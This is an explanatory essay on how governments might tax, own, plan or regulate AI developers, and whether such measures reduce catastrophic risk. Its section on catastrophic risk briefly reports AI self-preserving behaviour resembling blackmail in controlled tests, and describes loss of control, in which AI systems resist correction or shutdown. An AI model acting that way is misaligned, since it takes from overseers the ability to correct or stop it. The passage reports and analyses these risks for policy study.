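# Taxing and regulating AI companies for public purposes, and whether regulation lowers catastrophic risk

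## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI developer is a company that trains and sells advanced AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else; Google, Meta and xAI (now part of the rocket company SpaceX) develop models alongside other businesses. Governments can try to make such companies serve public purposes by taxing them, owning part of them, planning what they build, or making rules for how they behave. People who favour these measures tend to want both a share of the money and protection against disaster, but a measure that secures one may not secure the other.

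Whether the state can direct the gains and conduct of AI companies to public ends is a separate question from whether doing so makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a government takes 60 percent of a developer's profits and spends the money on pensions. If the developer's next model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it can do so just as well after the tax as before. A different developer could keep the public safe by testing every model for years, admitting inspectors and selling nothing a terrorist could use, but still give the public no benefit because it pays all its profits to a few hundred shareholders through a country with no corporate tax.

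The two questions are related because taxing AI companies may strengthen or weaken regulation. Tax revenue can pay for inspectors, but a government that has come to depend on a developer's profits has a reason not to slow the developer down.

### Four instruments

An example helps to distinguish the instruments. A developer wants to train a larger model, which it expects to bring in $10 billion of extra profit, but the model might help people make weapons.

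A 30 percent tax on a $10 billion profit raises $3 billion for the state, but the company still trains the model. A tax changes the company's decision only if it makes the project unprofitable or if the government levies it specifically on the dangerous feature.

With 30 percent of the shares, the state gets $3 billion if the company pays out its whole profit, and it also gets votes. But its votes can't change the outcome if the other 70 percent of shareholders want the model. A company can also issue shares that separate income from votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, describes two such classes. A single Class F share, which belongs to the founders' company, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no right to income. Class N shares, which mostly go to business partners, carry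 the same right to income as ordinary shares but almost no votes. A government that accepted the equivalent of Class N stock would own part of the company but have almost no say in it.

Under public planning, a public body, not firms, decides how much of something to build, when, who builds it and for what purpose. Here the planners would decide whether the developer's compute (its processing power, in practice chips and data centres) goes to the larger model, a smaller one, or something hospitals need that nobody would build for profit.

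Rules of conduct let the state limit what a company does. A law might forbid a company to release a model until it passes a test, but leave the company its money, its votes and every choice within that limit. A rule is binding if a company complies even when it would gain by breaking the rule, because somebody detects breaches and can punish or stop them. A company's own promise is different because the company can withdraw it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless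 the rest of the industry did too.

Not everyone thinks the state needs all four instruments. In *We Already Have Everything We Need to Regulate AI*, the labour journalist Nolan argues against proposals for the US government to take half the stock of the largest AI companies. He writes that the government can tax away half of a company's money if it wants it, and can pass a law to stop a company from doing something, so it does not need a seat on the board. A legislature does have more power over a company than a shareholder has, but a tax on profits raises nothing until there are profits, whereas shares have a price as soon as investors expect some. The instruments can also be combined. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that the law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend has suggested that AI companies pay their tax in stock,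 which would make the government a shareholder.

### Rent, harm to outsiders, and who pays a tax

Four ideas from economics recur in arguments about all of this.

The normal return is the risk-adjusted return that is just enough to get an investment made. If investors can earn 10 percent on other projects of similar risk, a data centre that costs $100 million has to bring in $10 million a year or nobody will build it.

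Economic rent is income above the normal return. If the same data centre brings in $25 million a year, $10 million of it is normal return and $15 million is rent. If a government took half the rent, $7.5 million, the owners would keep $17.5 million and would still have built the data centre. Economists like to tax rent because, in principle, doing so doesn't discourage any investment. By contrast, a 50 percent tax on all income would stop a weaker project that earns $12 million, because the owners would keep only $6 million, less than the normal return.

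Rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies, and nine fail and return nothing. The tenth has to return $11 billion for the investors to earn 10 percent overall. Most of that $11 billion looks like rent to anyone who ignores the nine failures, but taxing it as rent will discourage similar investments in the future.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. If a sale makes an AI developer and its customer $20 better off in total but makes a stranger $30 worse off, the sale still goes ahead, even though the three together lose $10. Some externalities of AI are local and ordinary, such as the costs that data centres impose on nearby towns. Others are much larger. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure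 against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so if a company worth $2 trillion did $10 trillion of harm, other people would bear at least $8 trillion of it.

Economists use the term incidence for who ultimately bears a tax. If a developer responds to a $10 tax on a $100 subscription by raising the price to $107, customers bear $7 of the tax and the developer bears $3, even though the developer sends the treasury the whole $10. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a US research group, told Bloomberg Government that consumers would end up paying a special tax on AI. How much of it they would pay depends on how easily they can switch to something untaxed, because a developer whose customers can leave has to absorb more of the tax. A tax on rent alone is harder to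 pass on. If $100 is the most profitable price before the tax, it is still the most profitable price when the state takes half of the profit.

### What the developers earn

The sums involved have grown large very quickly. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. It took in about $17 billion of that in the third quarter, when it had an operating loss (the shortfall from running the business, before financing and tax) of $567 million. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion that quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, compared with a loss of $10.1 billion the quarter before, according to reports compiled in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

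The two revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, as the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Forecasts from either company also don't deserve much trust. In October OpenAI put its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, as Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

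Little of this reaches the US treasury as corporate income tax. Ramzanali (2026) writes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not pay it because they are not profitable. This is hard to dispute for OpenAI, which loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in.

It is less clear whether Anthropic is profitable. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because the company's higher valuation raised the value of notes and similar instruments that investors can turn into shares. The operating loss was only $693 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile*. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable and points to its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion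 for the half-year.

Neither figure determines what the company owes in tax, because taxable profit is calculated under different rules. US law lets companies deduct domestic research spending and much equipment immediately. International Business Times' *Over 100 Profitable Corporations* reports that, as a result, 114 of 706 profitable US corporations paid no current federal income tax for 2025. Companies can also set past losses against later profits, and Anthropic's operating losses from 2023 to 2025 total about $11.6 billion. It probably owes little or nothing for 2026, though that could change within a year or two if revenue keeps growing faster than costs.

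Meanwhile, the stock market valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A 1 percent stake at that price is worth $20 billion, whether or not the company ever reports a taxable profit, though the stake would lose much of its value if the share price collapsed. So how much the public would receive, and when, depends a good deal on the choice of instrument.

The older technology companies do make profits. Ramzanali counts $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 for five of them: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. His concern stems from the make-up of the tax base. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes to raise $404 billion. If employers spend money on AI instead of wages, the government loses payroll tax, and it gains corporate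 tax only to the extent that the employers, the AI companies or their suppliers report profits. Economists disagree about whether AI will replace workers on a large scale.

### Catastrophic risk and the actors behind it

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or of humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. Layoffs, fraud and the hacking of a hospital can do serious harm, but not on that scale. A population could lose all say in its future without anyone dying at the time, so the two kinds of catastrophe don't always occur together.

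Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Companies have a legal motive to list every danger in such filings, because investors may sue over one that was left out, so a danger's inclusion is weak evidence of how likely it is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays the danger.

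A catastrophe of this kind could happen in three main ways. The most familiar is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm they could not otherwise have done. Anthropic's examples are cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons.

Another is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue something their operators did not intend and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. The evidence for this is partial. Anthropic says its models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors", some "resembling blackmail", and that its growing use of AI in its own research may push capabilities ahead of safety work, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Controlled tests have produced self-preserving behaviour of this sort. This behaviour is far less serious than a system nobody can stop, but it shows that training does not reliably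 produce the conduct a developer wants.

The remaining route is a seizure of power by a few people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and police, who could refuse orders. A group whose AI systems did that work would need far fewer people to cooperate, and might be impossible to remove once in power. The routes can also combine. For instance, a small group could use AI systems to take power and then lose control of them.

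Depending on the case, the party to be restrained may be a company or government officials. Fines and court orders can hurt a company because it has assets, offices and customers. Officials are harder to restrain because they direct the enforcement. Nolan worries that a corrupt administration would treat public shareholdings as a slush fund, and Anthropic has long warned about governments that use AI for surveillance.

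Small groups inside a company or a government pose a separate problem, because a penalty on the organisation may not affect the people who made the decision. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control the Class F share, and any four of them can decide an ordinary shareholder matter, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. An independent trust elects most of the board, which is a partial check, but Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company argues that reducing AI's risks requires fewer people to hold control. That may be true if those people are careful, but it does not reassure anyone who fears that a small group will seize power.

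AI systems have no property or liberty for a court to take away. For now, the law restrains them only through the people who build and run them, which works as long as those people control the systems.

### The argument and the objection

An unregulated AI developer will take too much risk, because it keeps most of the gain and other people would bear most of the loss. If the state uses binding rules, perhaps supported by taxes, ownership or planning, to make the dangerous choice worse for the developer than the safe one, the developer is less likely to cause a catastrophe. The objection is that rules bind only those whom their enforcers can defeat. A coalition of people, AI systems or both that could defeat the police, the courts and the army would obey the law only while it chose to. Both loss of control over AI and a seizure of power end with such a coalition.

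## Which taxes on AI companies could raise money

A government could tax AI companies' profit, their revenue, the tokens they sell, the chips they run on or the data centres that house the chips. This choice can matter more than the tax rate, because even a high rate raises very little if the thing taxed is close to zero or easy to move abroad. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that US lawmakers are arguing about which tax to adopt without having settled what it is for. Taxes meant to raise revenue have to be judged by different criteria from taxes meant to reduce danger. A good revenue tax is one that companies can't easily escape and that doesn't stop them from building useful things.

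### Profit and excess profit

The ordinary US federal corporate income tax is 21 percent of a company's taxable profit, which is its sales minus deductible costs. OpenAI and Anthropic probably owe little or none of it for now, and their profitable suppliers pay far less than the full rate. Ramzanali cites estimates from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, that put Alphabet's effective rate at 7.9 percent, Meta's at 3.6, Microsoft's at 2.4 and Amazon's at 1.4.

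Companies can also move profit to countries that tax it lightly. Suppose a developer's US branch sells $100 million of AI services at a cost of $60 million, leaving $40 million of taxable profit. If the company transfers ownership of the model to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, and the subsidiary charges the US branch a licence fee of $35 million, taxable profit in the US falls to $5 million. The tax authority can object that an independent buyer would have paid less, but nobody else sells a licence to that model, so there is no market price to compare the fee with.

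Shareholders bear most of a profit tax in the short run. If the tax leads the company to invest less, workers and customers later bear some of the cost.

An excess-profits tax would fall only on economic rent, which is profit above the normal return. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes a version that does this in theory, called a cash-flow tax. The company deducts its whole investment at once, cannot deduct interest, and receives money from the state when it makes a loss. At a rate of 30 percent, the deduction for a $100 million data centre is worth $30 million, so the owners put in only $70 million of their own. If the data centre earns $10 million a year, the state takes $3 million and the owners keep $7 million. That is a 10 percent return on their money, the same as without the tax, so the investment is no less attractive. If the data centre earns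 $25 million instead, the state takes 30 percent of that too.

The drawback is that the state must also share companies' losses. The treasury would have owed OpenAI very roughly $3.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, when the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Few legislatures would vote for that. They could instead let companies deduct losses from later profits, as the US does now, but a company that fails never gets to use those deductions, so the tax would penalise risky investments.

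Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would tax excess profits, digital advertising revenue and the use of AI, as measured by the data that AI systems generate (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The money would go into a fund for job programmes and higher unemployment benefits. The fund would start with $30 billion from the treasury and repay it over time. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it, and his office did not reply when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise. Combining the taxes makes some sense, since an excess-profits tax would collect nothing from a company like OpenAI for now, while Google and Meta would owe the advertising tax immediately.

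### Revenue

A revenue tax takes a percentage of a company's sales regardless of its costs, so it raises money even from unprofitable companies. It is hard on companies with thin margins. If two companies each sell $100 of services, and one makes a profit of $5 and the other $50, a 10 percent revenue tax turns the first company's profit into a $5 loss but takes only a fifth of the second's profit. Both will try to pass the tax on to their customers.

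At their third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $108 billion a year, so a 10 percent tax on that revenue would raise $10.8 billion. That is 0.6 percent of the $1.8 trillion the US expects from payroll taxes in 2026, so if AI reduced taxable wages by 0.6 percent, the lost payroll tax would cancel the gain. The tax would probably raise less than $10.8 billion, because some sales are in other countries, where governments may also want to tax those sales, and because higher prices would reduce sales.

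AI revenue is growing very fast, but even if the two companies' combined revenue grew tenfold, the tax would raise only $108 billion, or 6 percent of this year's payroll taxes. Replacing payroll taxes entirely at the same rate would take $18 trillion of AI revenue, more than half of what the US economy now produces in a year. So for now, a tax on developers can add to existing taxes but not replace them.

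Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a smaller tax in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which he introduced in the US Congress on 6 August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that a large AI company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more. These rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5 percent. The money would create jobs in building, infrastructure and care. At the lower rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay about $3.2 billion a year on their revenue.

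Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that companies would owe the higher of the two amounts so that they can't escape the tax by changing what counts as a token. The revenue rule would usually produce the higher amount. A company with $100 of AI revenue would owe $3 under that rule, and it would owe more under the token rule only if its tokens were worth over $150, which could happen if it gave many away.

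Linking the rate to unemployment brings in more money when more people need help. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, when AI companies' customers cut their spending, so developers would owe a higher rate for job losses that AI didn't cause. Casar's bill went to committee. Like Kelly's, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### If wages shrink

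About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. Korinek and Lockwood examine what happens to those taxes in two stages. In the first, AI takes over much of people's work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. (In the second, AI systems themselves absorb a growing share of it.)

Korinek and Lockwood's model starts with a standard formula for output, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines, buildings, chips), L is labour, and A is productivity. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and wages make up the rest, 1−α. A higher tax rate on wages, τ, leads people to work less, which lowers output. The number ε measures how strongly people respond to the tax. They find that the rate that raises the most money is 1/(1 + ε(1−α)), and that the most a government can collect, as a share of output,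 is (1−α)/(1 + ε(1−α)).

Suppose ε is 0.5. If capital receives a third of income, roughly as it does today, a labour tax can raise at most 50 percent of output. If capital receives 70 percent, the maximum falls to 26 percent. At 90 percent, it is under 10 percent, and raising that much would require taxing everyone's wages at more than 95 percent. All US taxes now total about 25 percent of output, so somewhere above a capital share of 70 percent, no tax on wages could raise as much as US taxes do today.

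These are shares, not dollar amounts. If AI made the economy five times larger, a labour tax could collect a smaller share of output and still raise more dollars than before. Wages also may not shrink as a share of income, since people may keep paying for work done by humans.

In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. Someone who has $100 and faces a 25 percent tax on purchases can buy $80 worth of goods, the same as if the state had taken 20 percent at the start. The tax applies equally whether the $100 came from wages or from shares in an AI company, so it still raises money when wages have mostly disappeared. It also doesn't discourage saving. If the person invests the $100 and it doubles, they can buy $160 worth of goods, twice what they could have bought at once. A 50 percent tax on investment income would leave them with $150 instead of $200,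 halving the gain from saving.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all current US taxes. It would be hardest on people who spend everything they earn, unless the government returned the money in equal payments to everyone, as in their model. A high rate also gives people more reason to buy off the books or do more for themselves at home. If these problems keep the rate too low, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best measure.

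They would also tax rents more heavily, especially rents from things nobody can make more of, such as land, radio spectrum and perhaps some unique datasets. Separating rent from normal returns is difficult and hardly worth the effort while capital's share of income is only a third, but it becomes more worthwhile as that share grows.

For the same reason, they would tax only the tokens that people buy for their own use. Say a furniture maker can produce its designs with $8 worth of tokens or $9 worth of other software. A 25 percent token tax raises the price of the tokens to $10, so the company switches to the software. The state collects nothing, and making the furniture costs $1 more than before. With a value-added tax (VAT), which most rich countries have, the state can tax the furniture when somebody buys it and not tax the company's tokens.

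But the US has no VAT, and exempting businesses there would remove most of the revenue. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so a token tax confined to personal use would raise little from it. The exemption would also undermine the goal of protecting jobs, because an employer that replaces its staff with AI is a business user. Casar's bill has no such general exemption. When an interviewer raised economists' view that a tax on corporate profits would be more efficient, Casar answered that AI use will grow along with unemployment, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI.

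Economic theory offers some support for Casar's side. Korinek and Lockwood mention a separate argument by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that when redistributing money is costly, it can be worth taxing technology that replaces workers, so that inventors put more effort into technology that helps workers. Such a tax stops working once labour has lost most of its value, because making workers more productive then adds little. The argument therefore favours taxing business use early, if at all.

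### Tokens

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), an Oxford paper, proposes a way to collect a token tax. The developer would add a percentage to the customer's bill, and that money would go to the government of the country where the customer is. At a 10 percent rate, a customer who buys $1 worth of tokens would pay another 10 cents. The company that provides the computing power would keep its own records of use, work out what the developer owes and report it to the tax authority.

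The cloud company first compares the developer's token count with its own logs, which doesn't require access to the inner workings of the model. If that doesn't settle the matter, it charges the developer according to the average token use for that kind of model. Norway similarly taxes oil companies based on an officially set price instead of the price they report. As a last resort, the developer must by law show outside auditors how the model generated its output.

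Only the last resort would work today, because the paper acknowledges that the two earlier checks depend on solving problems nobody has solved. A developer can split the same text into tokens in more than one way, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Models that reason before they answer also produce tokens that an auditor can't see. The paper still rates the token tax's "auditability" as high, which is odd given these problems.

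Most of this may be unnecessary, though, for a tax set as a percentage of the bill. AI companies already count tokens to charge their largest customers, according to an op-ed in The American Prospect. To check a 10 percent tax, an auditor would only have to add up the bills, as with any sales tax. The token count matters if the tax is a fixed sum per token, or if the customer pays a flat monthly fee and no bill records what the tokens were worth.

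A fixed charge per token and a percentage tax on sales can raise the same amount at first, but quickly raise different amounts if prices fall. Suppose a developer sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, for $1 billion. A charge of $1 per million tokens and a 10 percent tax would each raise $100 million. If the price then fell to $1 per million and the developer sold the same number of tokens, the charge would still raise $100 million, but the tax would raise only $10 million.

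| | Price per million tokens | Tokens sold | A 10% tax raises | A charge of $1 per million raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $10 | 100 trillion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Price falls, use grows fivefold | $1 | 500 trillion | $50 million | $500 million |
| Price falls, use grows twentyfold | $1 | 2,000 trillion | $200 million | $2 billion |

The fixed charge looks like the better source of money, but it has grown from a tenth of the pre-tax price to an amount equal to it. If the developer passes the charge on, customers pay $2 instead of $1, so use would probably not grow nearly as much as the table assumes. A small model that sells for 10 cents per million tokens would cost $1.10, eleven times as much, which would give customers a reason to choose expensive models over cheap ones. People would also pay more for the same sentence in languages that need more tokens to express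 it. A percentage tax avoids these problems, but the state's income falls if prices drop faster than use grows.

Irwin and colleagues conflate a fixed charge per token with a percentage of the price when they compare a token tax with a tax on FLOPs, the individual calculations a computer performs. They argue that if a developer finds a way to produce 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, the FLOP tax falls by half while the token tax stays the same. That is true of a fixed charge, but their tax is a percentage of the price, so it also falls by half if competition forces the developer to halve its price.

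Tom Steyer, an investor who ran for governor of California in 2026, has also called for a token tax. Such a tax would be harder for a state to enforce than for the federal government, because the state would have to establish which customers were within its borders, and a company with offices in several states could buy its tokens through an office in another state.

### Chips and data centres

A compute tax falls on whoever owns or uses processing power. The government could charge a percentage of the price of each chip, a yearly fee for owning it, or a sum per calculation. Chips are easier to count than tokens because they are physical objects and only a few companies make the advanced ones. But Korinek and Lockwood advise against such a tax in their first stage, except as a fallback, because it would lead people to build fewer chips. They would treat any monopoly profits a chipmaker earns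 differently, because the state can tax those without reducing the number of chips.

The US government has already taken a share of some chip sales, by agreement with the sellers and not through a tax law. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 chip there if the government received 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which left these arrangements open to legal challenge. They also gave the government a financial interest in sales that it restricts for national security. Whether Nvidia or its Chinese customers bear the cost depends on how good the Chinese alternatives are.

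Most of the political movement is towards taxing data centres, because they are unpopular and harder to hide than anything else an AI company uses. In August 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a white paper proposing a tax on data centres' gross receipts (everything they take in, before costs) at a "low single-digit rate". He predicts that the very large companies behind the data-centre boom would bear most of the tax, though that is not obvious. An independent operator that rents space to others has receipts to tax, but a company that runs its own models in its own data centre doesn't charge itself for using it. Unless the law assigns a value to that use, the largest companies could pay less than their smaller competitors. Wyden promises measures against avoidance.

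Wyden released a fuller draft in November with three other Democratic senators, including the party's leader, Chuck Schumer. According to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), the draft keeps the tax on gross receipts and removes several tax breaks for data centres. One of these is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year instead of over its useful life. On $1 billion of servers, that reduces the company's tax by $210 million in the first year. Without it, the company would save the same amount over several years.

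The draft is not yet a bill. Wyden is due to become the committee's chairman in 2027, which improves the draft's chances, but Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Akin expects that Congress is more likely to remove tax breaks than to adopt the new tax, because some Republicans also want to remove them. The firm has a commercial reason to alarm companies that might hire it, but the Republican bills it describes are real. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would end one of the same tax breaks, and Senator Bernie Moreno's would take back everything that states and towns give to large AI data centres.

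The sums are modest by federal standards. The Tax Foundation estimates that denying bonus depreciation to AI data centres, as Senator Mark Warner has proposed, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Representative Andrea Salinas has a bill to charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million. State tax breaks can cost as much as these taxes would raise. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

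Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, give a reason to tax chips and data centres rather than tokens in the long run. They model an economy in which production needs both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, thinking becomes so plentiful that growth is limited by the supply of physical capital. Income then goes to the owners of that capital, and the share going to AI software shrinks towards zero. A token tax is therefore useful at first, when a few people own and profit from the AI companies, but it becomes the least effective of the policies they compare once its base has shrunk. Taxes on capital, including compute, remain effective.

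Their models measure inequality, not revenue, and assume the government pays out the money equally to everyone. They also leave out how people and companies would respond to the tax, which is why Korinek and Lockwood are wary of taxing chips. So the two papers conflict less than they seem to. The finding about tokens depends on the price of AI services staying close to what those services contribute to production. If two or three developers had the only models worth using, they could keep their prices high, and a tax on their sales or profits would keep raising money for much longer.

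### Avoidance and relocation

The usual objection to all these taxes is that AI companies will leave. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge evidence that inventors and innovative companies move to places with lower taxes, so they would exempt small companies and phase in the tax only when AI profits become very large. A better answer is already in their design, which bases the tax on where the customer is. A developer that moves from San Francisco to Singapore still owes the US token tax on every American customer unless it stops selling to them.

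Companies can respond to a tax on data centres by building new ones elsewhere. Wyden's August proposal would partly address this by taxing the payments that US taxpayers make to use certain data centres, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). The article notes that SpaceX and Blue Origin want to put data centres in orbit. Their customers would still mostly be on the ground, where a government can tax what they pay.

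Profit is the easiest thing to move, because a company can do it through contracts between its own subsidiaries. Governments have responded with a global minimum tax of 15 percent on multinational companies with revenue of at least €750 million a year. If a developer reports $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, another country where it operates can collect the missing 10 percent, or $1 billion, so the company gains much less by moving the profit. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with US parent companies from the main rules, which covers nearly all the leading developers. A higher minimum for only the most profitable companies would be easier to defend than one for all companies, because more of the revenue would come from economic rent. It would need US agreement and would raise nothing from a developer that makes a loss.

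Countries that act alone in taxing American developers also risk retaliation. When European governments introduced digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue of large internet companies, the US threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But those laws didn't transfer money to Europe as a tax would, so the tariff threats are probably a better guide to how the US would respond.

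The objection that taxes will drive away investment is weaker at the rates in Casar's bill. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would take in $40 billion a year and have an operating loss of about $44 billion. A 3 percent revenue tax would cost it $1.2 billion a year and increase the loss by less than 3 percent. Investors who accept a $44 billion loss in the hope of enormous profits later are unlikely to change their minds over another $1.2 billion. A 10 percent tax would add $4 billion a year to OpenAI's loss. That rate might start to matter, particularly to smaller developers that find it harder to raise money.

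AI companies are also hard to define. OpenAI clearly is one, but Google puts AI into its search engine and earns money from ads, and Microsoft includes AI in its office software. If a law taxes revenue from AI services, these companies can call the AI free and charge for the rest. Casar's bill covers some dealings between affiliated companies, which makes it harder to hide AI revenue in a subsidiary, but someone still has to decide how much of a $30 software subscription pays for AI.

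Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another gap, because there may be no sale to tax. Under Casar's bill, a company that uses such a model to reduce its workforce costs pays the tax, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Tax inspectors would have to establish why the company adopted the model, and few companies would volunteer that they did so to cut workforce costs. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips, so that authorities know who can run powerful models privately. The register would cover a company with thousands of these chips, but it would probably miss a firm that runs a small model on a few ordinary computers. More firms would find it worthwhile to do that as the tax on tokens rose.

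## Whether a tax can make AI developers pay for the danger they create

A corrective tax charges a company for the harm it does to other people. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea in 1920. Suppose a factory makes a $50 profit on each barrel of paint, and the smoke does $70 of damage to the neighbours. The factory will make the paint if it isn't taxed. A $70 tax on the smoke from each barrel would make it stop, unless it could filter the smoke for less than $50. The rate has to match the harm, because a $20 tax would leave the factory polluting as before.

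The aim of such a tax is to reduce harmful conduct, not to raise money. Avi-Yonah (2025) points out in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* that a tax of this kind would raise nothing if it stopped the harmful conduct completely.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI. A tax on this risk would have to be collected before any disaster, because the company might not exist afterwards to pay it.

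### Putting a price on a catastrophe

The expected harm of a training run is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss. Suppose that training and releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). That makes the loss $100 trillion and the expected harm $1 billion, so the tax should be $1 billion.

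| Assumed chance of the disaster | Expected harm, and so the tax | A developer that expects $3 billion of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | Trains the model |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | Trains the model |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | Cancels it, unless it can make the model much safer |

Nobody knows which row is right, because no AI system has yet killed millions of people and so there is no record from which to calculate the risk, as a car insurer can from past crashes. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates are opinions about AI as a whole, so a tax inspector couldn't use them to compare the risk of one company's next model with another's.

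The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the disaster killed all eight billion people, the same $10 million per life would put the loss at $80 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that would justify a tax of $80 billion, about twice OpenAI's current annual revenue.

A legislature could deliberately set a low rate. If the true expected harm is $1 billion, a tax of $100 million will not stop any project worth doing, and it gives the developer some reason to be careful, provided the tax falls when the danger falls.

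### What the tax would fall on

A tax has to be based on something measurable, and nobody can measure danger directly. Compute is the obvious substitute, but it tracks danger poorly, since a large model that forecasts the weather could use far more compute than a small one that designs viruses. Developers can also avoid a tax that applies only above a certain size by stopping just short of it, which is why Faivre and Cen call such thresholds "brittle".

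They generally advise matching each tax to its harm. For the strain that data centres put on local power and water supplies, they consider a charge per kilowatt-hour or gallon, because the strain grows with use, which utilities already meter. They think privacy violations and discrimination may be unsuitable for any tax, because taxing them would imply that a company may commit as many as it can afford. For the risks of very large models, they suggest a tax on excess profits, which would take money from the companies that gain most, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't put a price on any particular danger. A developer with $5 billion of excess profit would owe the same tax whether its model was safe or dangerous.

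A flat tax on compute has a similar fault. Suppose two developers each owe $1 billion on equally large training runs. One spends $200 million on safeguards that cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, which lowers the expected harm by $900 million. It still owes the full tax, so it ends up $200 million worse off than its careless competitor. The tax may reduce the number of training runs, but it doesn't make each one safer.

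A rebate could partly fix this. If the government refunded $900 million to a developer that proved it had the safeguards, the developer would come out ahead by spending $200 million on them. Any refund over $200 million would be enough, even if it didn't match the harm, and it is much easier to find out what a safeguard costs than how many deaths it prevents.

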